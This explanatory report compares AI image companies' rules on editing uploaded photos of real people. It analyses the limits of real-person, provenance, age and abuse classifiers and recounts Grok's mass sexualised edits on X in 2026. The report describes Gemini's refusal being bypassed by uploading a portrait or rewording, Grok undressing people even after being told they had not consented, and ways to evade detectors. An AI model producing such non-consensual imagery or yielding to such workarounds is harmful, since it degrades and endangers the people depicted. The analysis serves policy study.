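OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026), it had also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT. Some of the same questions have since returned because a newer model, described in Стаценко's *OpenAI представила Images 2.6*, can turn photographs into short animations.

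### How the written rules compare

OpenAI's current usage policies have no special rule for editing, but they forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It is unclear whether the stricter guidance of July 2025 still applies. Under the newer wording, the test is whether the result could mislead people, rather than what the user uploaded. A user therefore needs a friend's consent to make a convincing picture of the friend in Lisbon, by whatever method, but not to turn the friend's photograph into an obvious cartoon.

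Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has no rule on editing either. It bans non-consensual intimate imagery, deceptive impersonation, and the use of personal data or biometrics without "legally-required consent". Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, goes further and lists using someone's image without their consent as an example of a privacy violation. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* invites adults to upload pictures for Gemini to change, suggesting edits such as new hairstyles and memes, but describes no step for establishing consent.

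The *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, an image-generation company, ban imagery of real people that could harass, abuse or defame them. A separate section on the Editor, the tool that changes existing pictures, largely repeats this ban. The main addition is a threat of "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to use the Editor to make sexualised images of real people.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, added its editing rule later. xAI (2025) prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and had nothing specific on altering photographs. In January 2026 the company blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. SpaceXSI (2026), the name on the policy since August, keeps the old prohibition and adds one on undressing real people or altering their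 images to show them in an intimate or sexual context. That is a lower threshold. A picture of a colleague in underwear on a hotel bed may not be pornographic, but it is certainly intimate.

| Rules | Does editing have its own rule? | When must the person consent? | How does the company check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | No | When a likeness could pass as authentic, or the content is intimate | The policy describes no advance check |
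| OpenAI, Sora until April 2026 | Yes | Whenever an upload shows a person | The uploader attests to it; characters gave control to the person shown |
| Google | No | Where the law requires it, and for intimate imagery | No advance check; a complaint form afterwards |
| Midjourney | Yes, for the Editor | No general requirement | No consent check; automatic blocks and user reports |
| SpaceXSI | Yes, for intimate or sexual alterations | The ban has no written exception for consent | No consent check; reports afterwards |

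Outside Sora, the companies mostly learn about missing consent when someone complains. Google has a form for people who believe that another user has "generated or altered" their likeness with its tools. They must be at least 18, sign in with a personal Google account, upload the picture and pass a selfie check to prove that they are the person in it, although the user who uploaded their face did not have to prove anything. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict that user's account, but removing the picture requires a different form. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a process that covers removal and applies to real photographs as well as images that AI created or altered.

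A rule that treats requests to generate and transform images alike can still fail for one of them. In September 2025, a journalist asked Gemini in words for a picture of a well-known politician, and it refused. When she uploaded his official portrait and asked Gemini to reimagine the person, it produced a recognisable likeness, she reported in Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo*. The same request failed a day later, although a reworded one eventually succeeded. The upload may have first worked where the text request failed because Google's safeguards checked for a name, which the portrait didn't include.

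Google has also made it harder to say what counts as an upload. Thurrott describes a feature that lets Gemini use a person's Google Photos library, including the labels they have given to people, so they can type a prompt without attaching a reference photograph. The resulting picture may still show a real friend or child, and a rule that applies only when someone attaches a file would not cover it. PhotoWorkout's *Google Photos Now Makes AI Images From Your Library, Kids Included* objects that a four-year-old, or a party guest who happened to be in the frame, never agreed to this. Google turned the feature on by default in the United States and left it off in the EU, Britain and Japan.

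### The case for stricter limits on uploads

OpenAI's leniency towards supplied text depends on the user already having the dangerous material. That reasoning doesn't apply to a harmless photograph of a colleague at an office party. The harmful picture doesn't exist until the tool makes the edit, so the tool adds nearly all of the risk. That risk also falls on the colleague, who had no part in the conversation and can lose a job or a marriage over the result.

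Forging such a picture used to take skill and time. The article *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy* describes the December 2025 model as reducing the work to typing a sentence. Each improvement in likeness since then has worsened the problem. OpenAI warns in the Images 2.5 system card that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes without safeguards.

The usual reply, that abusers can use other tools, is weaker for photographs than for text. Digital Camera World argues that a determined abuser will go elsewhere, and OpenAI defends translating supplied text partly on the ground that other software can do it. Everyone's computer already has a spell-checker, but somebody who wants to humiliate a former partner, and whom ChatGPT has refused, has to find another image tool and perhaps learn to use it. Some will give up, but nobody knows how many, so this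 part of the case relies on a guess, though a reasonable one, about how much effort people will make.

The argument supports limits on edits that could degrade, sexualise or falsely incriminate the person shown. It is strongest for private people, whom the model couldn't depict without the upload. It doesn't justify suspicion of every uploaded face, since an edit such as correcting red eyes wrongs nobody.

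### What the limits cost ordinary users

Most people who upload a photograph of someone want something harmless. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) promotes trying on clothes and hairstyles, and Willison tests new models by having them add a bear to his selfie. Read literally, the July 2025 consent rule would have required a bride to get explicit permission from eighty guests before brightening a wedding photograph, and would have barred her from restoring a portrait of her dead grandfather because he could not consent. Almost nobody follows a rule like that, so it is mainly useful for punishing people after something has gone wrong.

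Automatic checks cause a different problem. In *Image Generation*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that requests to put a woman in a witch costume often succeeded only after the user added "modesty tights". On Google's forum, Cheche complained in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* that Gemini had for a time rejected photographs of faces, often without giving a reason. These are anecdotes from annoyed customers, but the complaint about missing explanations is fair, because a user who doesn't know why a request failed can't tell whether to rephrase it or drop it.

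Medical uses are harder to handle because a legitimate image can resemble a prohibited one. A surgeon planning a breast reconstruction might want to show a patient the likely result on her own photograph. The patient has consented, but the image tool has no access to the signed form in the clinic's files. A nudity filter would treat the surgeon's request much like a stalker's. Specialist software with verified users could handle such requests better than a general chatbot.

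Journalists sometimes edit photographs to protect the people in them. A newspaper that blurs demonstrators' faces often can't ask for their consent, so a strict consent rule would forbid the edit. Satirists don't want to ask, and such a rule would let politicians veto any unflattering caricature, including the good ones. OpenAI cited satire and political speech when it relaxed its ban on public figures in 2025. Willison (2025) reports in *27th March 2025* that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* likewise announced exceptions for some artistic and journalistic work. Midjourney's guidelines are stricter and class "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" as potentially forbidden content.

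OpenAI once published figures on how often its checks block legitimate requests, though not for uploads alone. In its 2025 tests with human attackers, prompt and output blocking by themselves gave a safe result in 95.5% of cases and let through 94.1% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the safe share to 97.1% but cut the share of acceptable requests that succeeded to 85.6%. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, the same step cut the share of acceptable requests that succeeded from 91.7% to 79.5%. The 2026 system cards report only how often forbidden pictures get through, so a parent who wants the jam stain removed from a photograph can't look up how often such requests are blocked.

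## Whether software can tell that an upload shows a real person

A rule that protects people in uploaded photographs depends on recognising a *real-person input*, meaning an uploaded picture of a real, identifiable person. No single test can do this, because it requires answering six smaller questions.

| Question | Usual method | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a person in the picture? | A classifier trained on labelled pictures | A figure reflected in a shop window |
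| Is the picture photorealistic? | A classifier | A heavily retouched portrait |
| Did a camera take it, or did AI make it? | Traces in the pixels, or data attached to the file | A screenshot of a picture from a new generator |
| Who is the person? | Comparison with known faces | Somebody who is in no database |
| How old are they? | An estimate from the face | A young-looking adult |
| Did they agree to the edit? | None that uses the picture alone | Every case |

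Whether a picture came from a camera or an AI generator doesn't determine whether it shows a real person. A generator can produce a deepfake of a real senator, and a photograph may show only a waxwork. If a company exempted AI-generated uploads from its rules on real people, those rules would not protect the senator from the deepfake.

### People and photorealism

Software is good at detecting people in images. In 2025 OpenAI published test results for the classifier it used to stop users from editing photographs of children. It tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images, some photorealistic and some not. In the results below, precision is the share of the classifier's positive answers that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it found.

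| Label | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The classifier missed about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people. It also wrongly flagged about 210 pictures, roughly one in nine of those without a photorealistic person. It was less accurate at telling adults from children and failed to label about 206 of the 919 adults as adults, probably because it is biased towards "child" in doubtful cases.

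None of these figures measures how well software can tell whether the person exists. A generated portrait of someone who doesn't exist counts as a photorealistic adult if it looks enough like a photograph. OpenAI's September 2026 system card describes newer checks on uploads but gives no accuracy figure for recognising real people.

### Error rates at scale

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 pictures to a large service, and 600,000 of them show real people. A detector that finds 98% of those misses 12,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 400,000, the service restricts 20,000 drawings, landscapes and generated characters by mistake.

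About 97% of this detector's alarms would be correct, but that figure depends on what people upload. If $p$ is the share of uploads that show real people, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

On a site for illustrators, where perhaps 5% of uploads show real people, the same detector would be right only about half the time when it flagged an upload as showing a real person. A company can reduce either false alarms or missed real people by changing the score at which a picture is flagged, but reducing one increases the other.

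Most of the 12,000 missed pictures would be harmless, since most edits are. An abuser, however, can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of slipping through, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

which passes one half at 35 attempts. In practice a detector tends to give the same answer to the same file, so the user would have to alter the picture each time, for instance by cropping it or adding a filter that makes it look painted. A service that notices 35 rejected uploads from one account can stop this. A service that judges each upload separately can't.

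### Camera photographs and generated pictures

Developers usually train a classifier to tell photographs from generated pictures, using many examples of both, sometimes more than 100,000 of each. The classifier learns to detect statistical traces that generators leave in the pixels, many of which people can't see. It works best on pictures from the generators in its training set, and its accuracy can drop on pictures from a new generator, which may leave different traces.

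Ordinary handling also weakens the traces. Most phones and websites use JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding fine detail, where much of the evidence is. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, and cropping removes context that the classifier might have used. A high score on files straight from a generator is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will work on a picture that has passed through two messaging apps.

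People aren't a dependable backup for software. A generated face can look exactly like a photograph, and whether people spot one depends on how long they look and how complicated the scene is. Mangled hands or impossible reflections show that some pictures are generated, but a tightly cropped portrait offers few such clues. Knowing the person's face helps only a little.

For a rule on real people, the worst mistake is to treat a real photograph as AI-generated, and a user can cause it deliberately. An image-to-image editor set to a strength of 0.1 rebuilds every pixel in a photograph of a real woman but barely changes how she looks. Because the result carries a generator's traces, a detector that labels it as AI-generated is correct, even though the image still shows her face.

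### When provenance data is missing

Another way to find out where a picture came from is to check its *provenance data*, metadata or a watermark that records the file's origin and edits. ChatGPT's pictures carry both. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says in a July update that developers can now check files for these signals automatically.

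According to the service's manual, OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a "detected" result is evidence of one particular signal, not a complete history of the file. A "not detected" result doesn't show that a camera took the picture, because somebody may have removed the metadata, or a screenshot may have weakened the watermark. The picture may also come from an older OpenAI model that added no signals, or from another company's generator, which the service doesn't look for. The two signals can also give different results, as in the manual's sample, where a file has valid metadata but no detectable watermark.

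How much a missing signal reveals depends on how many generated pictures carry one. Let $a$ be the share of uploads that AI made, and $s$ the share of those that still have a detectable signal. If camera photographs never set off the check, then

$$P(\text{AI-made} \mid \text{no signal}) = \frac{a\,(1-s)}{a\,(1-s) + (1-a)}$$

If 40% of uploads were AI-made and half of those kept their signal, an upload without one would still have a 25% chance of being AI-made. If nine in ten kept it, the chance would fall to about 6%. A missing signal will therefore become more informative if more companies adopt marks that survive ordinary use, but it will never prove that an upload isn't AI-made, because some people will remove the marks deliberately.

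A signal can also mislead when it is present. ChatGPT marks the pictures it makes from both uploads and text, so a user could have it brighten a photograph of a neighbour and then take the marked result to another tool. If that tool treated the mark as proof that the picture showed nobody real, it would let the user edit the neighbour's face as if it were invented. A signature that a camera adds at capture is better evidence that an image is a photograph, although the camera may have photographed a screen.

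### Recognising a face

Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. To put a name to an upload, the software compares its list with those of known people and looks for a close enough match. With $N$ people in the database and a chance $m$ of a false match in each comparison, the expected number of false matches per upload is

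$$N \times m$$

Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, a database of 100 million people would produce about 100 wrong names for each upload. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the software would miss more true matches, especially in blurred pictures or side views.

The database is a bigger obstacle. A company can collect photographs of senators and film stars, but to recognise private people too, it would have to keep biometric records of enormous numbers of people who have never used its product. Keeping those records would seriously invade their privacy, even if the purpose was to prevent another kind of privacy violation.

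General-purpose AI models can also name people in pictures. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision)*, the safety document for an early model that could interpret photographs, describes tests of this ability on pictures of celebrities, politicians, and semi-private and private individuals. The pictures included portraits of members of Congress and images from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. OpenAI treated the ability as a risk to control, but enforcing a rule about named people requires a similar ability.

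Checking whether an upload shows the user is much easier, because the software only has to compare it with a fresh selfie. A service could use this check to let people edit photographs of themselves more freely, but it wouldn't help with a picture of a friend.

### Estimating age

Age matters because companies ban some edits of children that they allow for adults. In May 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of face software, reported on six age-estimation programs. The average error on a large set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Newer programs are probably more accurate, but visa photographs are an easy case because they have good light, a plain background and a face turned to the camera.

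An average error of three years is poor for deciding who is under 18, even though it is impressive for guessing an adult's age. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, which is a simplification, a program with an average error of 3.1 years would estimate that a 17-year-old was at least 18 about 40% of the time. If a company required an estimate of at least 25 before treating anyone as an adult, it would wrongly accept only about 2% of 17-year-olds, but it would also turn away 78% of 22-year-olds.

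A generated person, such as one made from the prompt "a young woman", has no real age, so a program can estimate only how old the figure looks.

### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Matching uploads against known child sexual abuse images can't catch new ones, so companies also use classifiers. Classifiers have become more important as people use AI to produce such material, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release of its new classifier.

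The new classifier, which OpenAI presented in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* in November 2026, gives a separate signal for whether abuse material may be AI-generated. It is free for approved organisations. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. According to ROOST, no developer had published one for such a classifier before.

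Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images. So if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The number of innocent pictures flagged would fall from 800 to 320. Reviewers would have fewer images to check, and fewer users would have a harmless family photograph examined by a stranger. The 48% figure doesn't measure how much abuse both tools miss.

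Three companies tested the classifier early. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of its high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the first measures precision, the second measures recall, and the third also depends on the company's policy for banning people.

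The model card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children and on some demographic groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abuse images in the first group two and a half to four times as often. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier protects Black children much less than other children. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap. Other developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can say whether their classifiers do better.

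OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST also highlights the model card's explanation that precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, which follows from the formula above. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. If half the images in a test set are abusive, nearly every flag will be correct. In a million ordinary uploads that include ten abuse images, the same classifier would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 1,000. Human review is therefore necessary even with a very accurate classifier.

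This kind of screening covers only part of the problem for an editing tool. It detects abuse that is already visible in the upload, so an ordinary school photograph correctly passes, regardless of the edit the user intends.

### Why consent can't be read from pixels

Suppose a woman uploads a photograph of herself in her garden to an image tool for editing, and her former partner uploads an exact copy from another account. She has agreed to the edit in the first case but not in the second. Any program that uses only the picture must give both users the same answer, since the copies are identical. More training data won't fix this, because the file doesn't show whether she consented.

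Details that suggest consent are poor evidence of it. Someone who smiles and poses has agreed to a photograph, not to every later use of it. A selfie suggests that the person shown took the picture, but people often send selfies to partners, and the uploader may be a former partner.

A company therefore has to find out from people whether an upload shows a real person, through a promise from the uploader, a selfie check, or permission settings like those Sora gave the people it depicted. Any of these methods can fail, but they all rely on someone who might know.

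### Image editors that check nothing

All these methods work only if somebody runs them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let anyone use a model in a browser. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports an investigation of Spaces for the watchdog AI Forensics.

The study collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generation task, up to 100 for each, and used a language model to read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on the output, and none checked the user's prompt or the uploaded picture. The study then prompted the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces to show a woman topless in the same pose, and seven produced the image. To avoid harming anyone, the test used an AI-generated picture of a woman, so it doesn't show whether the models treat pictures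 of real people differently.

To find out what users ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. About 790 of these (73%) were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the upload, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

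The investigators call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. It may be a lower bound for Hugging Face's openly sexual tools, but it can't be one for image editors in general, because people whom ChatGPT refuses have a reason to seek out a site like this. The error messages may also have inflated the count, since frustrated users could have reworded a request and tried again. The investigators kept no account data with which to check for this.

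Bouchaud and Semenzin found recognisable individuals in only 3.6% of requests, and they write that it is unclear how many of the rest showed real people rather than AI-generated ones. They had a capable vision model and time to study the results, but still couldn't answer a question that an automatic check would have to settle in seconds.

Two days after they published, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She noted that the company had reportedly called it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform, and asked whether it had ever tried. Each Space runs its own code, so a single filter would be hard to build for all of them. But the few Spaces that did check their output mostly used a ready-made safety function for Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face could require something similar before listing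 an image editor in its search results.

### Models that already contain a person's face

Even a perfect check on uploads would miss a model already fine-tuned on a person's photographs. A user who runs such a model uploads no photograph, so input blocking can check only the prompt, which may identify the person only by a made-up word.

Making such a model takes about 20 pictures, a consumer-grade computer and 15 minutes, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. The technique is LoRA, which stores changes to a model in a small add-on file. The underlying study, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities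 to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96% of the models targeted women.

After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, people re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face under generic names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing one byte changes the hash. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* reported that researchers who studied requests on Civitai from before the ban found that 86% of deepfake requests involved LoRA files, which can produce any number of pictures.

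In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen such files for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress. The filenames showed that the files were meant for a model used mainly to generate pornography. Hugging Face's policy already banned sexual content made without explicit consent, and the company had removed some similar files after reports the year before.

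Someone who runs such a file on their own computer faces no check. When a company runs it for them, the company can inspect the output, but it again has the problem of recognising a private person's face. The site that hosts the file may be the most practical place to act. Its staff can generate a few test pictures and ask the uploader whose face it is and whether that person agreed. This takes time, but they have to do it only once per file, whereas an ordinary editing service would have to ask about every photograph.

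### Restricting all sexualised photorealistic people

A company can avoid most of these questions by refusing to make any sexualised photorealistic picture of a person, real or not. It then needs to judge only whether the output is sexual and whether it looks like a photograph, and a program can estimate both from the finished picture. The rule works the same way whether the user uploads a photograph, names a celebrity or uses a fine-tuned model, as long as the company runs the model itself.

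A narrower rule would refuse sexualised edits of any uploaded picture but allow such pictures from text alone. This uses the distinction between transformation and generation instead of detecting real people, with the advantage that software can always check whether a user attached a file. Suppose that 1% of the million uploads in the invented example came with a request for a sexualised edit, in the same proportions as before. That makes 6,000 pictures of real people and 4,000 others. The 98% detector would miss 120 real people and wrongly refuse 200 of the other requests. Refusing all 10,000 would miss no real people but would wrongly refuse 3,800 more requests than the detector, or about 32 for each additional real person protected.

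Disappointing 32 users seems reasonable if it prevents one fake nude, particularly as determined abusers would get more than 2% of their pictures past a detector. The narrower rule does fail when people use fine-tuned models or prompt with famous names, since neither requires an upload.

The broad rule blocks more legitimate requests, such as those from an adult who wants to edit their own picture, a novelist who wants a cover for an erotic romance, or a teacher preparing a sex-education leaflet. Bouchaud and Semenzin condemn fake nudes of real people, but they do not oppose erotic images as such and accept that people can make them legitimately and with consent. The word "sexualised" is also hard to apply, since a swimwear advertisement and a degrading edit of a colleague in a bikini can show equally little clothing. Rodriguez and colleagues note that researchers have documented demographic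 disparities in image filters for years, so wrongful refusals may affect some groups more than others.

In 2025, OpenAI tested its rules on erotic content and measured how often its safeguards wrongly refused acceptable requests. With prompt and output blocking, the system gave a safe result in 97.1% of conversations written by human testers and let through 91.2% of acceptable requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the safe share by 0.8 percentage points and lowered the share of acceptable requests that succeeded by 2.8 points. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer wrongful refusals.

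The 2026 results for sexual prompts are less certain than they look. OpenAI reported failure rates of 0.52% for Sunburst, its more precise model, and 2.07% for the older Images 2.0. These rates match one and four failures, respectively, on a set of 193 prompts. With so few prompts, Sunburst's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Both rules leave gaps. A ban that covers only photorealistic pictures allows an explicit cartoon of a named colleague, which can humiliate them without fooling anybody. Neither rule covers a fabricated picture of a woman in handcuffs outside a jeweller's shop, because the picture isn't sexual.

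## Grok's edits of real people's photographs in 2026

In January 2026 the social media platform X adopted a version of the narrower rule just described, limiting sexualised edits of photographs more strictly than sexualised pictures made from text. X did this after users had spent about two weeks publicly telling its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs.

### From the editing feature to the new rules

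Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that replies to users' posts. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit a picture that somebody else had posted. A user could find a holiday photograph of a woman they didn't know and tell Grok to put her in a bikini. The Grok account would immediately post the result as a public reply, and the woman might find it under her own post. Most nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or near-nude picture, instead give the user a private file and let them decide whether to share it.

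The trend may have started with adult performers who wanted sexual pictures of themselves. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) describes how users then flooded Grok's account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or pose them sexually. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Musk, told Fortune (2026) that users were turning pictures from her X profile into sexual ones. At first, journalists who asked about the problem got only the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

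According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X limited Grok's image-editing feature to paying subscribers on 9 January. Payment details make users easier to trace, which may deter those who rely on anonymity. But subscribers could still make the same edits without the consent of the person in the photograph. X announced further rules on 14 January, the day California opened an investigation.

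### What the rules of 14 January covered

In the statement, which DW quotes, X's safety team said it had stopped all users from using the Grok account to edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". X also said it would block users from generating such images of real people in places where the law forbids them. TechSpot reported that X, in the same post, kept image creation through the Grok account limited to paying subscribers.

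| Request | Grok account on X | Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a photograph of a real person into a bikini | Blocked for all users | Not covered |
| Generate a real person in a bikini from words | Blocked only where illegal | Not covered |
| Generate an invented person in a bikini | No new limit on content | Not covered |

Sources disagree about where the ban on edits in the first row applies. The Associated Press reported that this ban, too, applied only where such edits are illegal, whereas *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as covering every jurisdiction. The second reading fits X's statement better, because X attached the condition about local law only to the sentence on generating images.

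Both parts of the rule concern real people who might be harmed, so the difference between them comes from the method. In a country with no law against these pictures, a user couldn't have Grok edit a film still of a famous actress but could type her name and ask for the same scene. If the model can reproduce her face accurately, the two pictures might be indistinguishable, and she would have the same reason to object to both.

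There is a reasonable defence of treating edits and generation differently. The images on X came largely from requests to alter photographs, and a worldwide ban on edits protected private people, whom Grok couldn't depict from a name alone. Countries also disagree about how far the public may mock or fantasise about celebrities, which gives a global company some excuse for following local law. However, this disagreement justifies allowing unflattering pictures of senators more than it justifies allowing pictures of them in their underwear.

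The geoblock normally depends on where the user appears to be, but the person in the picture may live elsewhere. A user in a country without such a law could generate a picture of a British singer, and people in Britain could then see it on X. A user can also appear to be abroad by routing their connection through another country.

To apply its policy as worded, X also has to tell an edit from a generated picture. A user could attach the photograph of the woman in the garden and ask for "a woman who looks like this, on a beach". If X treated the request as generation, her protection would depend on the user's country.

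The "revealing clothing" test doesn't mention degrading poses or injuries, although users had asked Grok for both. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes pictures of children in sexualised positions and some that showed them suffering physical harm. But the announced ban was also broad. It had no exception for consent, so a woman couldn't use the Grok account to try a swimsuit on her own photograph. The loss is small because she can do this with a shop's own software, without posting the result in public.

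A more important gap was that the rules covered only Grok on X, while the same company also offered Grok through a separate app and website. A person who wanted to humiliate a colleague could make the picture there and post it on X.

### How many pictures Grok made

Bouchaud published the first large analysis, *Grok Unleashed* (2026), for AI Forensics on 5 January. He collected about 20,000 images the Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 50,000 posts that mentioned the account. In 53% of the images, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

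The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh tracked everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times estimated that in nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, of which at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

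The highest total comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit group. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 9 January. It then scaled the result up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made in that time. With $k$ sexualised images in a sample of $n$, and $T$ images in total, the estimate is

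$$\hat N = T\,\frac{k}{n}$$

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures. An analysis assisted by AI counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, which gives about 3 million. Chance in the sampling adds very little uncertainty. With $p = k/n$, the 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\;T\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

or roughly 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is much less precise. The Center put it at about 23,000 sexualised images, which implies only about 100 in the sample, and the same formula then gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500. Neither range allows for mistakes by the software that did the sorting, which had to judge both age and whether a picture was sexual.

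These totals are easier to compare as hourly rates.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Images per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh, reported by Bloomberg | 24 hours | Suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported by The Decoder | 11 days | Sexualised images of anyone | 11,400 |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differing definitions. The New York Times reported that the Center had also estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, about 39% of its total. Bouchaud's percentages imply that 43% of his sample showed women in minimal clothing. Three teams using different dates and definitions therefore estimated that such images of women made up around two-fifths of Grok's output.

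These totals count finished pictures, not victims. Some pictures showed invented people, and some showed people who had asked for the edit themselves. It is also impossible to tell from a finished picture alone whether Grok made it from a photograph or only from words. Requests are better evidence on this point. CIR's *Grok’d* examined 1,625 requests for abusive images made on 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexualised. Because CIR selected only abusive requests, its figures show whom abusers targeted, not how common abuse was.

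### Whether the restrictions worked

By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). X announced its new rules late on the 14th, so they probably don't explain most of the fall. The limit to paying users may have caused it, or X may have added safeguards before announcing them.

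The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the editing function would still undress people, and TechSpot cited reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Some of these failures may have reflected an ordinary delay in rolling out the change. A week later, The New York Times found that Grok would still put women in leotards, which suggests that the block responded more to particular garments than to the sexual purpose of a request.

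AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that Grok's own app and website would produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X, so the gap in the written rules also existed in practice. Images from the Grok account went straight to the public, while those made on the website at first reached only the user. It therefore made some sense for X to deal with the account first, but much less sense to deal with the account alone.

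In the most damaging result, Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A photograph can't show whether its subject consented, but in these cases users had told Grok that the subject had not.

### Investigations and national blocks

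Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Formal investigations have been much slower, and California's has apparently not yet produced a public finding.

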